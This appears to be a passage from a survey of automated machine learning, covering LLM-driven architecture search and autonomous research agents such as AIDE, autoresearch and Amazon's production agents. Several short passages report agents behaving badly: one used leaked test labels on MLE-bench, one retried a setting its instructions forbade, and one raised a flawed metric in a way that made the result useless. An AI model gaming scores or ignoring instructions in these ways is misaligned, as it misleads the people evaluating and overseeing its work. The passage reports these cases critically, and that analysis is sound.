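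Users can still test a model on their own data, but they have to choose a test that matches their purpose, which the model can't infer from the data. Purucker and colleagues give the example of two people with the same table of card payments. Alice wants to find fraud among past payments, so she can test on randomly chosen rows. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he must train on older payments and test on newer ones, or his score will be too high.

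Testing for unfairness is harder. According to the documentation for Google Research's model, *TabFM 1.0.0 (PyTorch)*, its performance on minority groups "is not fully characterised", and users should test it themselves. But a clinic may have only 20 patients from such a group. Even if the model is right about all 20, its true error rate for the group could plausibly be as high as 14%. Measuring that rate properly would require records from many clinics, which neither the clinic nor the model's designers usually have.

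## Language models that propose designs, 2023 to 2026

A pretrained language model can write the code for a new network. Since 2023, researchers have used such models to generate the candidate networks in automated searches.

In most earlier searches, people wrote a list of parts and the program combined them. AutoML-Zero replaced such lists with basic arithmetic, but almost every candidate it generated was useless. A language model trained on large amounts of human-written code avoids much of this trade-off, because it can write any network that Python can express and its code tends to resemble code that people have found useful.

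### Evolution with a language model

*EvoPrompting* (Chen, Dohan and So, 2023) puts a language model inside an evolutionary search. A 62-billion-parameter Google model writes each new network after seeing two parents, whereas regularised evolution made a random change to one parent. The prompt shows each parent's code under a heading that gives its parameter count and validation accuracy. It ends with a third heading that sets targets for the new network, 90% of the smaller parent's size and 102% of the better parent's accuracy, and the model continues the text by writing the code. For example, if the smaller parent has 4,800 parameters and the better parent's accuracy is 86.5%, the targets are about 4,300 parameters and 88%.

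Each round uses ten prompts and takes 16 networks from each, so ten rounds give 1,600 candidates. The program trains them and multiplies each network's size by its validation error. The networks with the lowest products become the next parents. This score can favor a small network that only guesses over a larger, more accurate one. On a task with ten classes, a guessing network with 100 parameters has an error of 90% and a product of 90, while a network with 4,000 parameters and an error of 10% has a product of 400. The designers therefore discarded every network whose error was above a fixed limit.

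On a miniature digit dataset, the search found smaller and more accurate networks than the human-designed ones it started from. Selection was essential to this result. Asking the language model for the same number of networks without evolution worked much worse, and so did choosing parents at random.

A harder test used networks that learn to imitate 30 textbook algorithms. Chen and colleagues searched for designs on three of the algorithms, then tried five of the new designs on all 30. The new designs beat the best earlier network on 21 algorithms, sometimes by a lot. For example, accuracy on heapsort rose from 31.0% to 69.9%. The comparison somewhat favours the new designs, because the results list only the best of the five for each algorithm. The language model also rewrote only one component of the network, which people had chosen.

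### Features from column names

Deep Feature Synthesis could average a column of numbers but had no information about what the column meant. CAAFE, introduced in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023), gives a language model a description of the dataset, the names and types of the columns, the share of missing values and ten sample rows. The model writes Python code for a new feature and a comment explaining why it should help. CAAFE runs the code, trains TabPFN with and without the feature on ten random splits, and keeps the feature if accuracy and AUC improve on average. It repeats this process ten times.

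One dataset lists finished games of tic-tac-toe, with a column for each square, and the task is to predict whether x won. GPT-4 wrote a feature that counts the lines o has completed. This count can't be read from any single square, but anyone who knows the rules would think of it. In the published example, two rounds of new features raised the validation AUC from 0.888 to 1.

With GPT-4, CAAFE improved the test results on 11 of 14 datasets and raised the average AUC from 0.798 to 0.822. The tic-tac-toe dataset accounts for about three quarters of that rise, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.006. Some of the older datasets might have been in GPT-4's pretraining data, so Hollmann and colleagues included four that appeared after its training cutoff. CAAFE improved the results on all four, by about 0.004 on average. A language model's general knowledge therefore helps a lot when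 the columns leave out an obvious concept, but only slightly on most tables.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which evolves whole programs instead of single functions. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) sets out its loop:

1. The system picks a good program from a database, sometimes with others for comparison.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, with a description of the task.
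3. Gemini models reply with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the code to put in its place.
4. An evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The system adds the program and its score to the database, and deletes some programs when the database is full.

The user typically supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). A smaller Gemini model produces many ideas quickly, and a larger one produces fewer but better ones.

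Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several gains inside the company. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Dividing large matrix multiplications into better-sized pieces sped up a kernel, a small program that runs directly on the chips, by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve had no description of the hardware and relied on measured running times, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). It also sped up a common implementation of attention by up to 32.5%.

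AlphaEvolve has also redesigned a training procedure. Google DeepMind gave it the outline of a program that uses gradient descent to search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Over 15 edits, AlphaEvolve changed the optimiser, the starting weights, the loss function and the range of hyperparameters. The resulting program found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

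A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's TPU chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a chip's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers.

Kernels suit this method well because a program can check their output and time them within seconds. Testing a new network architecture requires a training run, and the resulting score depends partly on chance.

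### ASI-ARCH and its critics

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) took on that harder problem in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. An ordinary transformer compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention instead keeps a summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. Their system, ASI-ARCH, searched for improvements to DeltaNet, a linear-attention network.

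ASI-ARCH divides the work between language models in three roles. The first proposes a change and writes the code, drawing on earlier results and about 150 notes from published papers. The second trains the network and fixes crashes. The third compares the result with similar designs and records what seems to have helped. Each candidate's score gives equal weight to its training loss, its benchmark results, and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

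The system trained 1,773 small networks, of which 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the system's other checks. The team enlarged about 150 of these to 340 million parameters, and 105 beat the existing designs at that size. They then trained five designs at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01% over 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human-designed model.

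The first version of the paper, in July 2025, compared this to the moment when the program AlphaGo surprised professional Go players, and described the system as superintelligence for AI research. Critics thought the results were far too small to justify such language. They suspected that many of the winners had scored well by chance, and they pointed out that a language model used as a judge may reward a persuasive description. They also objected to a "scaling law" for scientific discovery based on one graph, in which the number of successful designs rose steadily with computation. That number is a poor measure of progress, because it also rises when a search keeps producing slight variations on one good design. The revised paper has a plainer title and abstract.

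The published scores support some of this criticism. The best network beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight tests that had guided the search, but by only 0.25 on the six new ones. A single test can also move the average a lot. An improved version of DeltaNet scored 6.6 points below the original on one set of yes-or-no questions, which alone lowered its average by almost half a point. The five new networks trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 1.4 to 2 times as much memory.

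There is better evidence that some of the ideas were useful. Xu and colleagues had the system turn its best designs into general rules and apply them to three other networks. All three improved, one by 2.05 points and the others by 0.35 and 0.14. But most of the ideas were familiar. A language model traced each part of the designs to its source and attributed 52% to published papers, 38% to the system's own experiments and 10% to original invention. Among the 105 best designs, it attributed only 7% to original invention.

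Later work has made more modest claims and searched more efficiently. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes the 105 networks as having surpassed DeltaNet. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a search that evaluated only 63 candidates. Its best network adds a second, simpler memory to an existing design. The simpler memory learns first, and the original one then learns to correct the remaining error. This network beat three recent networks in the search, and its advantage held at 1.3 billion parameters.

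### AgentNAS

In these systems, a language model proposes every candidate. AgentNAS, which Jeong and colleagues presented in July 2026, instead switches to a conventional search partway through.

In the first phase, a language model examines the data and proposes up to eight networks at a time, each with its own training settings. The program trains each network for 30% of the planned passes, with a limit of one hour, and shows the model the results. After at most 160 trials, the program trains the best eight in full and keeps the one with the best validation score as the seed.

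In the second phase, the language model divides the seed into slots and writes alternatives for each. Most slots hold a whole stage of the network, such as three convolutional blocks in a row. Others sit between stages and are empty unless the search adds something, such as a step that rescales the values. One more slot multiplies the learning rate by a number from 0.25 to 4. With up to 20 slots and up to eight alternatives for each, there are as many as 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. An early version had a slot for every operation, which allowed up to 10⁹⁰ combinations.

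In the third phase, regularised evolution searches these combinations with at most 160 further trials, so the whole process tests at most 320 networks. The rival method einspace, whose search space people wrote as a kind of grammar, tests 500 to 1,000.

Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on the ten tasks of NAS-Bench-360 and seven from another benchmark. It had the best result on 11 of the 17.

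| Task | Best earlier result | Language model's seed | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs projected onto a sphere (% error) | 48.23 | 45.08 | 38.71 |
| Grids of four photographs (% error) | 7.72 | 11.20 | 8.48 |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals (% error) | 6.37 | 8.35 | 8.04 |
| Cosmic rays in telescope images (1 − AUC) | 0.127 | 0.065 | 0.051 |
| Flow of a fluid (relative error) | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
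| DNA sequences (1 − AUC) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The seeds alone beat the best earlier result on ten tasks. The search then improved on the seed in most cases, but not for fluid flow or DNA.

These figures come from one run per task. Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks with ten random seeds, and the error on the spherical photographs averaged 47.42% before the search and 45.21% after it. The 38.71% was one of the best of the ten runs. The average still beats the earlier record of 48.23%, but the average gain from the search was about 2 points, not 6. The search brought a statistically significant improvement on three of the six tasks. On the other three, the average error was slightly higher after the search.

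The training settings account for only part of the gains. On the spherical photographs, 160 trials reduced the error from 77.32% to 68.41% when the language model could change only the settings of its first network. The error fell to 45.08% when it could also change the architecture. Training had mattered more in the DARTS space.

### Why the language model levels off

The language model improved its designs quickly and then stopped making progress. Jeong and colleagues compared giving it more trials at that point, up to 480 in total, with switching to the conventional search. With the same total number of trials, switching gave better networks for several combinations of task and language model, but not all.

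They attribute this to how each method uses earlier results. A language model writes each network largely from scratch, so two proposals may differ in many ways, and it's hard to tell which difference mattered. The evolutionary search changes one or two slots in a good network and keeps the change if the score improves. It can also find alternatives that work well only together.

The search method mattered less than the slots. Random search within the slots did about as well as evolution, winning on three of six tasks. Earlier controlled comparisons had found much the same for search spaces that people designed. A poor set of alternatives also limits the search, whether a person or a language model wrote it. For fluid flow, one language model gave the most important layers several alternatives that all kept the same central operation, and the search found nothing better than the seed. A stronger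 model included a different operation, and the search selected it. Weaker models sometimes wrote alternatives that didn't work at all.

### Changing a network while it trains

All these methods design a network before training it. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (November 2026) reports early results from an agent that redesigns a network during training. The agent examines the network's internal values, looks for something the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the training goal, the update rule or the architecture. Some changes insert a "code layer", a short program that becomes part of the network. Ordinary training then adjusts the rest of the network, including how much it relies on the new layer. To decide where to insert a layer, the agent devised a measure of where the network lacks something it needs, which the company calls the phantom gradient.

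In one experiment, a transformer learned classical algorithms from examples of certain sizes and failed on sizes in between. Training for twice as long did not fix the problem, but code layers raised its accuracy on those sizes from 33% to 79%. This task suits the method unusually well, because a short program can carry out such an algorithm exactly. doubleAI acknowledges that code can't capture the countless statistical patterns in large datasets. In another experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model being improved, and its score on two mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%. Such contests have only a few dozen problems, so the gain is a few more correct answers.

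A related method edits a model's weights directly instead of training it. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve a small language model this way. Astra changed roughly 128,000 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit repaired a known fault that made the model repeat itself endlessly, so much of the gain probably came from abilities it already had. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises the team for releasing complete logs but finds the eight experiments uneven, since some cover thousands of trials and others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

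### Who writes the search space

Language models can now write the list of parts, but people still set its limits. In AgentNAS, people chose the kinds of slot, the maximum number of alternatives and the one-hour limit on trials, which favours small networks. ASI-ARCH relied on notes that people had compiled from the literature. People may not be needed for that step, since notes compiled by GPT-5.5 worked about as well in a shorter rerun.

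The designs are code, so people can read them. doubleAI calls many of its agent's layers "alien", but some designs are easy to follow. In one AgentNAS task, which was to predict the winner from a chess position, the language model designed a network with a separate branch for each type of piece, although it had not been told that the data came from chess. The search then replaced a filter in every branch with a single filter where the branches meet. Readers can see that change in the code, but only further experiments could show why it helped.

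People still define what counts as a good design, which can take longer than the search. AlphaEvolve's users supply a description of the problem, a starting program and a way to score the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months revising what they had asked for, because some of their requirements became clear only after they saw the system's solutions.

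## Agents that run the experiments, 2024 to 2026

In AlphaEvolve and AgentNAS, a language model writes the candidates, but a conventional program controls when the model is called and how each candidate's score is used. An agent controls more of the process, from inspecting the data to choosing the next experiment.

### AIDE's tree of programs

The company Weco AI released AIDE, an early agent of this kind, in 2024. AIDE searches a tree in which every node is a complete Python script that loads the data, trains a model and prints a validation score. At each step, a language model drafts a new script, repairs one that crashed, or makes a single change to one that works.

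AIDE chooses each step by a fixed rule. It starts with a few draft scripts, then mostly modifies the best one so far, occasionally repairing one that crashed. Suppose two drafts for an image task reach 84% and 81% accuracy and a third crashes. AIDE repairs the third, which reaches only 79%, so it returns to the first. Adding mirrored images raises that script's accuracy to 86%, so AIDE modifies the new version next. If a new learning rate then lowers accuracy to 85%, AIDE goes back to the 86% script and tries something else. Because AIDE makes one change at a time, comparing the scores shows roughly what effect each change had.

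This search space is much larger than TPOT's or auto-sklearn's, but people wrote the search strategy, and it is simple. AIDE submits the script with the best validation score, so that score tends to overestimate how well the script will do on new data, as in any other search.

### Seventy-five Kaggle contests

OpenAI published MLE-bench, a test for such agents, in October 2024. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), engineers screened 586 Kaggle contests and kept 75. They judged that an experienced engineer could solve 22 of these in under two hours, 38 in two to ten hours, and 15 in more than ten. Kaggle doesn't release its test answers, so *MLE-bench* splits each contest's public training data into a new training set and a new test set. An agent normally has 24 hours to submit predictions, and a grading program scores them and compares the result with the human leaderboard. In contests with at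 least 1,000 teams, the top 10% win bronze, the top 5% silver, and the top ten teams, plus one more for every 500 entrants, gold. The main measure is the share of contests in which the agent wins any medal.

The best combination in the original paper, *MLE-bench*, was AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, which won medals in 16.9% of the contests. The program around the language model mattered a lot. With the same model, GPT-4o, AIDE won medals in 8.6% of contests and two other agents in 4.9% and 1.6%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks* reports that eight attempts per contest doubled o1-preview's rate to 34.1%.

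Scores have risen quickly since then. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports an average of 70.2% over three runs, and *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 57 medals in the 75 contests, or 76.0%.

| Agent | Date | Time limit (hours) | Contests with a medal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview | October 2024 | 24 | 17.1 |
| AIRA-dojo with o3 | May 2025 | 24 | 31.6 |
| MLEvolve | February 2026 | 12 | 61.3 |
| ScienceFlow | August 2026 | 24 | 70.2 |
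| Pro² Agent | November 2026 | 48 | 76.0 |

The rise is clear, but the conditions varied. Pro² Agent had twice the usual time, and teams used different hardware. Many of the contests are also years old, so agents can download better pretrained models than the human entrants had. The language models' pretraining data may also have included the winning solutions.

Another problem is that four of the benchmark's contests leak answers, according to OpenAI. In one, where the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza succeeded, a column with the giver's username reveals the answer. The top entry in an April 2026 copy of OpenAI's leaderboard scored 77.8%, but its makers acknowledged that their agent used leaked test labels. Other agents may have exploited leaks without their makers noticing, which may have raised their scores too. The four contests can add at most 5.3 points to a score,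 so leaks can't explain most of the progress.

Medals are also a coarse measure. *MLE-World* (2026) cites a contest to spot cactuses in aerial photographs, where 150 teams have a perfect score of 1, so an agent that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. In one of the paper's comparisons, AIDE won twice as many gold medals as a rival agent, 11.8% against 5.9%, but the rival placed 10 percentile points higher on average. A gold-medal score can also be far from perfect. For a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives a loss of 1.096 for a trivial entry and 0.984 for the gold threshold, while a perfect entry would score 0.

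Newer agents also make the choice that AIDE left to a fixed rule. In *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the language model decides which script to continue, when to go back and when to give up on an idea. GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3% of the 22 easiest contests, compared with 35.9% for AIDE with o1-preview. Du and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model on other Kaggle contests, rewarding experiments that ran, improved on the last result or reached a medal. Its medal rate on the same 22 contests rose from 37.9% to 72.7%, one contest short of GPT-5.6 Sol.

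### The AI Scientist

MLE-bench gives an agent the question, the data and the metric. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic collaborators presented in August 2024, chooses its own question. It proposes ideas in machine learning, checks them against published papers, runs experiments, and writes and reviews a paper. The first version started from code templates that people had written. The second, in 2025, dropped the templates and ran its experiments with a tree search much like AIDE's.

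Sakana AI submitted three papers written by the second version of its system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

An agent's paper can satisfy human reviewers at a workshop, but people had picked the three submissions from a larger number. Workshops also accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana AI itself judged that none of the three met the conference's standard. Reviewers rarely rerun the code, so their scores are weak evidence that the experiments were sound. The accepted paper reported that an idea had not worked. This suited a workshop on negative results, but it does not show whether the system can find improvements.

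### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, took a narrower approach in March 2026. His program contains a small language model and the code to train it on one GPU, and an agent tries to improve the training. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes the loop:

1. A person writes instructions for the agent in a plain text file.
2. The agent edits one file, which contains the network, the optimiser and the training loop.
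3. The program trains the model for exactly five minutes.
4. A second file, which the agent must not change, measures the result on validation text.
5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old version. Then it tries another edit.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is the number of bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{t} -\log_2 q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

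Here B is the length of the validation text in bytes, and q is the probability that the model gives to each piece of text x after reading the earlier ones. If the model gives a four-byte piece a probability of 1/16, that piece takes 4 bits to encode, or 1 bit per byte. Lower scores are better. Measuring per byte keeps scores comparable even if an edit changes how the program splits text into pieces.

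The fixed time also makes different designs comparable, but the result depends on the hardware. Karpathy points out that the best design for five minutes on one GPU may not be the best on another.

Karpathy let an agent run for two days on a 12-layer model, as Kahn (2026) describes in *'The Karpathy Loop'*. The agent tried about 700 changes, and about 20 helped. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) lists some of them, including changes to regularisation, attention, the starting weights and the constants in AdamW. Karpathy then applied the helpful changes to a 24-layer model and measured how long eight GPUs took to train it to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, on a set of 22 tests. The time fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The project's record had fallen to 1.65 hours by 14 March, according to RepoPilot.

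The gain looks real, judging by Karpathy's notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard*. Before the changes, he trained the same model seven times, and its test scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, with three runs below GPT-2's 0.2565. After the changes, five shorter runs averaged 0.269. The improvement also carried over to a model twice as deep.

Some of the 20 changes may not have helped, because a rule that keeps any edit with a better score will sometimes keep one that scored better by chance. Prime Intellect, which ran a larger search of the same kind, tested for this by removing each part of its final recipe in turn. Removing some parts improved the record.

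METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, argues that public challenges like this are useful because they allow a comparison with human progress on the same task. In an earlier *nanochat* entry, days before the agent's result, Karpathy switched to training text that another contributor had found, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. This one change saved 27%, more than twice as much as the agent's 20 changes. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent can't change the training text, because the data is in the file it must not edit.

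Critics objected that autoresearch was AutoML under a new name. One reader on Hacker News noted that the successful changes all looked like hyperparameter tuning and asked how Bayesian optimisation would do with the same number of runs. Karpathy answered that the agent could rewrite the code in any way, learn from earlier results and use tools, and he dismissed older architecture search as useless by comparison. But he conceded that, without more specific instructions, the agent tended towards something like tuning.

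### Nine methods on Karpathy's task

Ferreira and colleagues ran the comparison the reader had asked for. They gave nine methods the same five-minute training task, 24 hours of GPU time each, and three repetitions with different random seeds. Four were older search methods: TPE, SMAC, CMA-ES and random search. A language model made the decisions in four others, and the ninth was a hybrid. One of the language-model methods rewrote the training code freely, as in autoresearch, while the other eight methods chose values for the same 14 settings.

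The main comparison used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. Ferreira and colleagues then repeated two of the methods with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average of the three best scores, with the standard deviation, for a selection of methods. The starting code scored about 0.991.

| Method | Bits per byte | Trials that ran out of memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (hybrid) with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17 |
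| Centaur with Qwen 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15 |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 editing code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5 |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16 |
| Qwen 27B editing code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12 |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56 |
| Qwen 27B choosing 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1 |

When Qwen could only choose settings, it did worse than random search. Its changes were about a seventh the size of TPE's, so it stayed close to the starting point. Two other language-model methods made large changes between trials and ran out of memory in about half of their trials or more, although they had information about which earlier trials had failed. TPE learned to avoid the regions where trials ran out of memory.

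Freedom to edit the code helped Qwen a lot, and Opus 4.6 did better still. Opus and TPE differ by 0.0002, about a tenth of the typical variation between repetitions of either method. That difference is too small to rank them, though Ferreira and colleagues write that Opus "still falls short" of TPE. But TPE would take less time overall, because the 24 hours exclude the time the language model spends thinking.

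### Centaur

The hybrid is called Centaur. CMA-ES, which keeps a probability distribution over the settings, proposes every trial. In 30% of trials, a language model is given the proposal, the centre, size and shape of the distribution, the five best results and the last 20 trials. It may replace the proposal, and it nearly always does. CMA-ES then updates its distribution from the result, whether or not the language model replaced the proposal.

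One trial shows what the language model adds. CMA-ES had proposed processing 61 sequences at a time, with 133,143 pieces of text per update. The language model changed these to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit a GPU's hardware, and switched every layer to a form of attention that needs less memory. The trial set a new best score for that run. CMA-ES works only with numbers, so it could make such a change only by chance.

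Centaur's lead over TPE is more convincing than TPE's lead over Opus, but still uncertain. With three repetitions each, chance would produce a gap of 0.0029 about one time in ten. The best single run of plain CMA-ES reached 0.9741, almost the same as Centaur's average with Opus. It's also unclear how much Centaur depends on a strong model. With a tiny 0.8-billion-parameter model making 10% of the choices, Centaur scored 0.9744 in two runs. When Qwen 27B made 80% of the choices, the score worsened to 0.9902.

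The study covers one task and uses models from early 2026. Its agents also lacked some abilities Karpathy had emphasised. They had no tools and no access to papers or the internet, and Ferreira and colleagues switched off Qwen's extended reasoning. A newer agent with these abilities might well beat TPE.

### Five tries instead of three hundred

Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, tested a wider range of tasks. They took 30 recent research projects, from image recognition to reinforcement learning, and listed the settings that a method could change in each. Every method saw the result of a baseline run and then had five tries, usually with about a tenth of the original training. The score for a task is

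$$\frac{\text{result of the last try} - \text{baseline}}{\text{published result} - \text{baseline}}$$

with limits of −1 and 1, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means matching the published result.

| Method | Average score | Tasks improved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 60 |
| Variant of BOHB | 0.018 | 46 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 49 |
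| TPE | −0.113 | 40 |

Here the agents clearly beat TPE even though they only chose settings, the approach that had given their worst results on Karpathy's task. This is probably mainly because there were so few trials. TPE had over 300 on Karpathy's task, but after five it has hardly any results to learn from. A language model starts with knowledge of which learning rates usually work, and it can read the training logs. When Huai and colleagues hid the results of earlier trials from Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052, so it had been using the feedback as well as its prior knowledge.

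The scoring also favoured the agents because it counts the last try, while anyone tuning a real model would keep the best. Random search's fifth try is no better on average than its first, so under this rule it gained nothing from having five tries. The strongest agents were tested once each, and Claude's final settings failed to beat the baseline on 7 of the 30 tasks.

### What explains 94% of the variance

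*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) seems to contradict Karpathy's critics. Two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on the task of telling dashcam videos with a collision or near miss from ordinary ones. The agents chose a pretrained network to turn each frame into features, a second network to combine the frames, and various training settings. The discrete choices alone allowed 108,000 combinations.

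Li grouped the experiments by their pair of networks and calculated how much of the variation in scores lay between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g\,(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_g \sum_i (y_{gi} - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here y is the score of one experiment, n is the number of experiments in a group, and a bar marks an average over one group or over all experiments. The result was 0.94, meaning that architecture explained 94% of the variance and the settings 6%. Li concludes from this that the agents were searching for architectures.

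The figure depends heavily on which experiments are included. It comes from 838 of the 10,469, and it fell to 50% when Li took ten from each group. It also depends on how bad the worst options were. If two networks average 0.90 and 0.55, and settings move each score by about 0.02, architecture explains 99% of the variance. If the second network averages 0.88 instead, architecture explains only 20%, although settings still move the scores by the same amount.

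Li's data resembled the first case. V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video, did far better than networks pretrained on single images, and all of the top 100 experiments used it. Among experiments with V-JEPA 2, the choice of the second network explained only 3.5% of the variance. The 94% therefore mostly reflects the choice of V-JEPA 2. It also doesn't measure the agents' skill, since architecture explained 75% of the variance in 31 random experiments that Li ran without agents on a second set of videos.

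A better test of the agents is Li's comparison with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and random search's was 0.965, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These scores are hard to reconcile with the 0.9245 that Li gives as the best of the whole campaign, so the gap between them is more informative than the scores themselves. The agents did better, but random search is a weak baseline. Li also tested a version of TPE, but it could choose only among experiments that the agents had already proposed, so the results don't show how TPE would have done alone.

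Software bugs affected the campaign more than any choice of network did. One loaded the wrong data split, so 8,730 experiments ran on a contaminated test set. Two others made the code silently ignore the agents' choices of loss function and frame pooling method, and the agents kept drawing conclusions from settings that had no effect. People found and fixed the bugs. The best score rose from 0.848 before the first fix to 0.9245 after the last, and Li attributes most of the improvement to the repairs.

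### Why both results can stand

Ferreira's methods started from code that an expert had already tuned, and their search space had no decision left as important as which type of network to use. The best method improved the code's score by less than 2%. The remaining gains came largely from balancing numerical settings against a memory limit, which TPE does well when it has hundreds of short trials. Li's agents chose from a list of very different networks, so knowing that a video task calls for a video network helped more than careful tuning.

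The studies also used different baselines. Li's agents beat random search, but random search came near the bottom of Ferreira's table, so the agents could still lose to TPE. TPE can also choose between networks, and given a list that included V-JEPA 2, it would probably have found that network within a few dozen trials. Running TPE over Li's full set of 108,000 combinations would show how much of the agents' advantage remains once a person has written a good list.

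## What people still decide when agents run the experiments, 2026

By 2026, several companies were using research agents on models that serve customers. An experiment on such a model can take most of a day, and a better score on past data doesn't always mean a better service. The companies' reports describe which work people handed to the agents and where people had to step in.

### Amazon's twelve weeks

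In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied Karpathy's loop to Amazon's book recommendations. Over twelve weeks, they ran more than 220 experiments on two separately developed systems.

The first system turns each book into a list of 128 numbers and recommends the books with the most similar lists. Its metric, Recall@6, measures how often the six nearest books include the one a customer bought next. Engineers had put four weeks of work into the system and reached 3.79%. Each of the agents' experiments took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs.

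Three language-model agents shared the work. A "Researcher" wrote a complete training script for each experiment, and a "Code Fixer" repaired the script before it ran. A "Criticizer" suggested a new direction in a few sentences, but only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments.

| Stage of the project | Best Recall@6 (%) | Relative to hand tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers tuning by hand | 3.79 | 1.00 |
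| Researcher changing only settings and architecture | 3.73 | 0.98 |
| Researcher rewriting all the training code | 4.17 | 1.10 |
| Code Fixer added | 5.48 | 1.45 |
| Criticizer added | 6.90 | 1.82 |

Chandran and colleagues credit the later gains to the added agents, but the later stages also had more earlier experiments to build on. The 1.82-fold gain comes from the best of the final model's 11 test dates. The average over those dates was 6.18%, and the 1.63-fold gain it represents is a better estimate. Both figures are based on past purchases, and a trial with live customers was still under way.

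One useful change went beyond the goal that people had set. The hand-tuned system covered only the 17% of books that someone had bought together with another book. During an unrelated experiment, the Researcher noticed this gap and added a small network that places the remaining books by their text. Coverage rose 5.8-fold in a single experiment. People had included statistics about the data in the agent's instructions, and Chandran and colleagues think that without those statistics, the agent would have kept improving results for the same 17%.

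### Five ways the agents went wrong

The second system was much quicker to train, and its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes. Four kinds of failure occurred in both systems. A fifth, a flawed metric, occurred only in the second.

| Failure | Example | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile infrastructure | Eleven experiments in a row failed because the evaluator ran out of time | Checked code before long runs and automatically undid failed changes after short ones |
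| Forgotten results | The agent retried a failed training length at least six times, although its instructions forbade it | Stored findings where later runs could read them, which helped only partly |
| Stuck search | Five experiments in a row changed the score by at most 0.008 | Had the Criticizer or a person choose a new direction |
| Disregard for cost | Ten experiments on one added training goal brought almost no benefit | Checked code before long runs, but found no way to make the agent weigh cost against likely gain |
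| Flawed metric | The agent raised the score in a way that made the result useless | Added other measures and inspected results between runs, which helped only partly |

Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight weeks of engineers' work. The estimate is generous because it includes work on failed and repeated experiments that an engineer might never have run.

### Book groups too small to browse

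The flawed metric belonged to a system that gives each book a sequence of codes, a little like a library shelf mark. Books with the same first code form a broad group, those that also share the second code form a narrower one, and so on. People wanted groups of similar books, so they defined a score called weighted coherence:

$$\text{coherence} = 0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3$$

Each L is the average similarity between books in the same group at that level. The broadest groups count most because customers see them most often. Random groups scored 0.26, and two to three days of hand tuning had reached 0.348.

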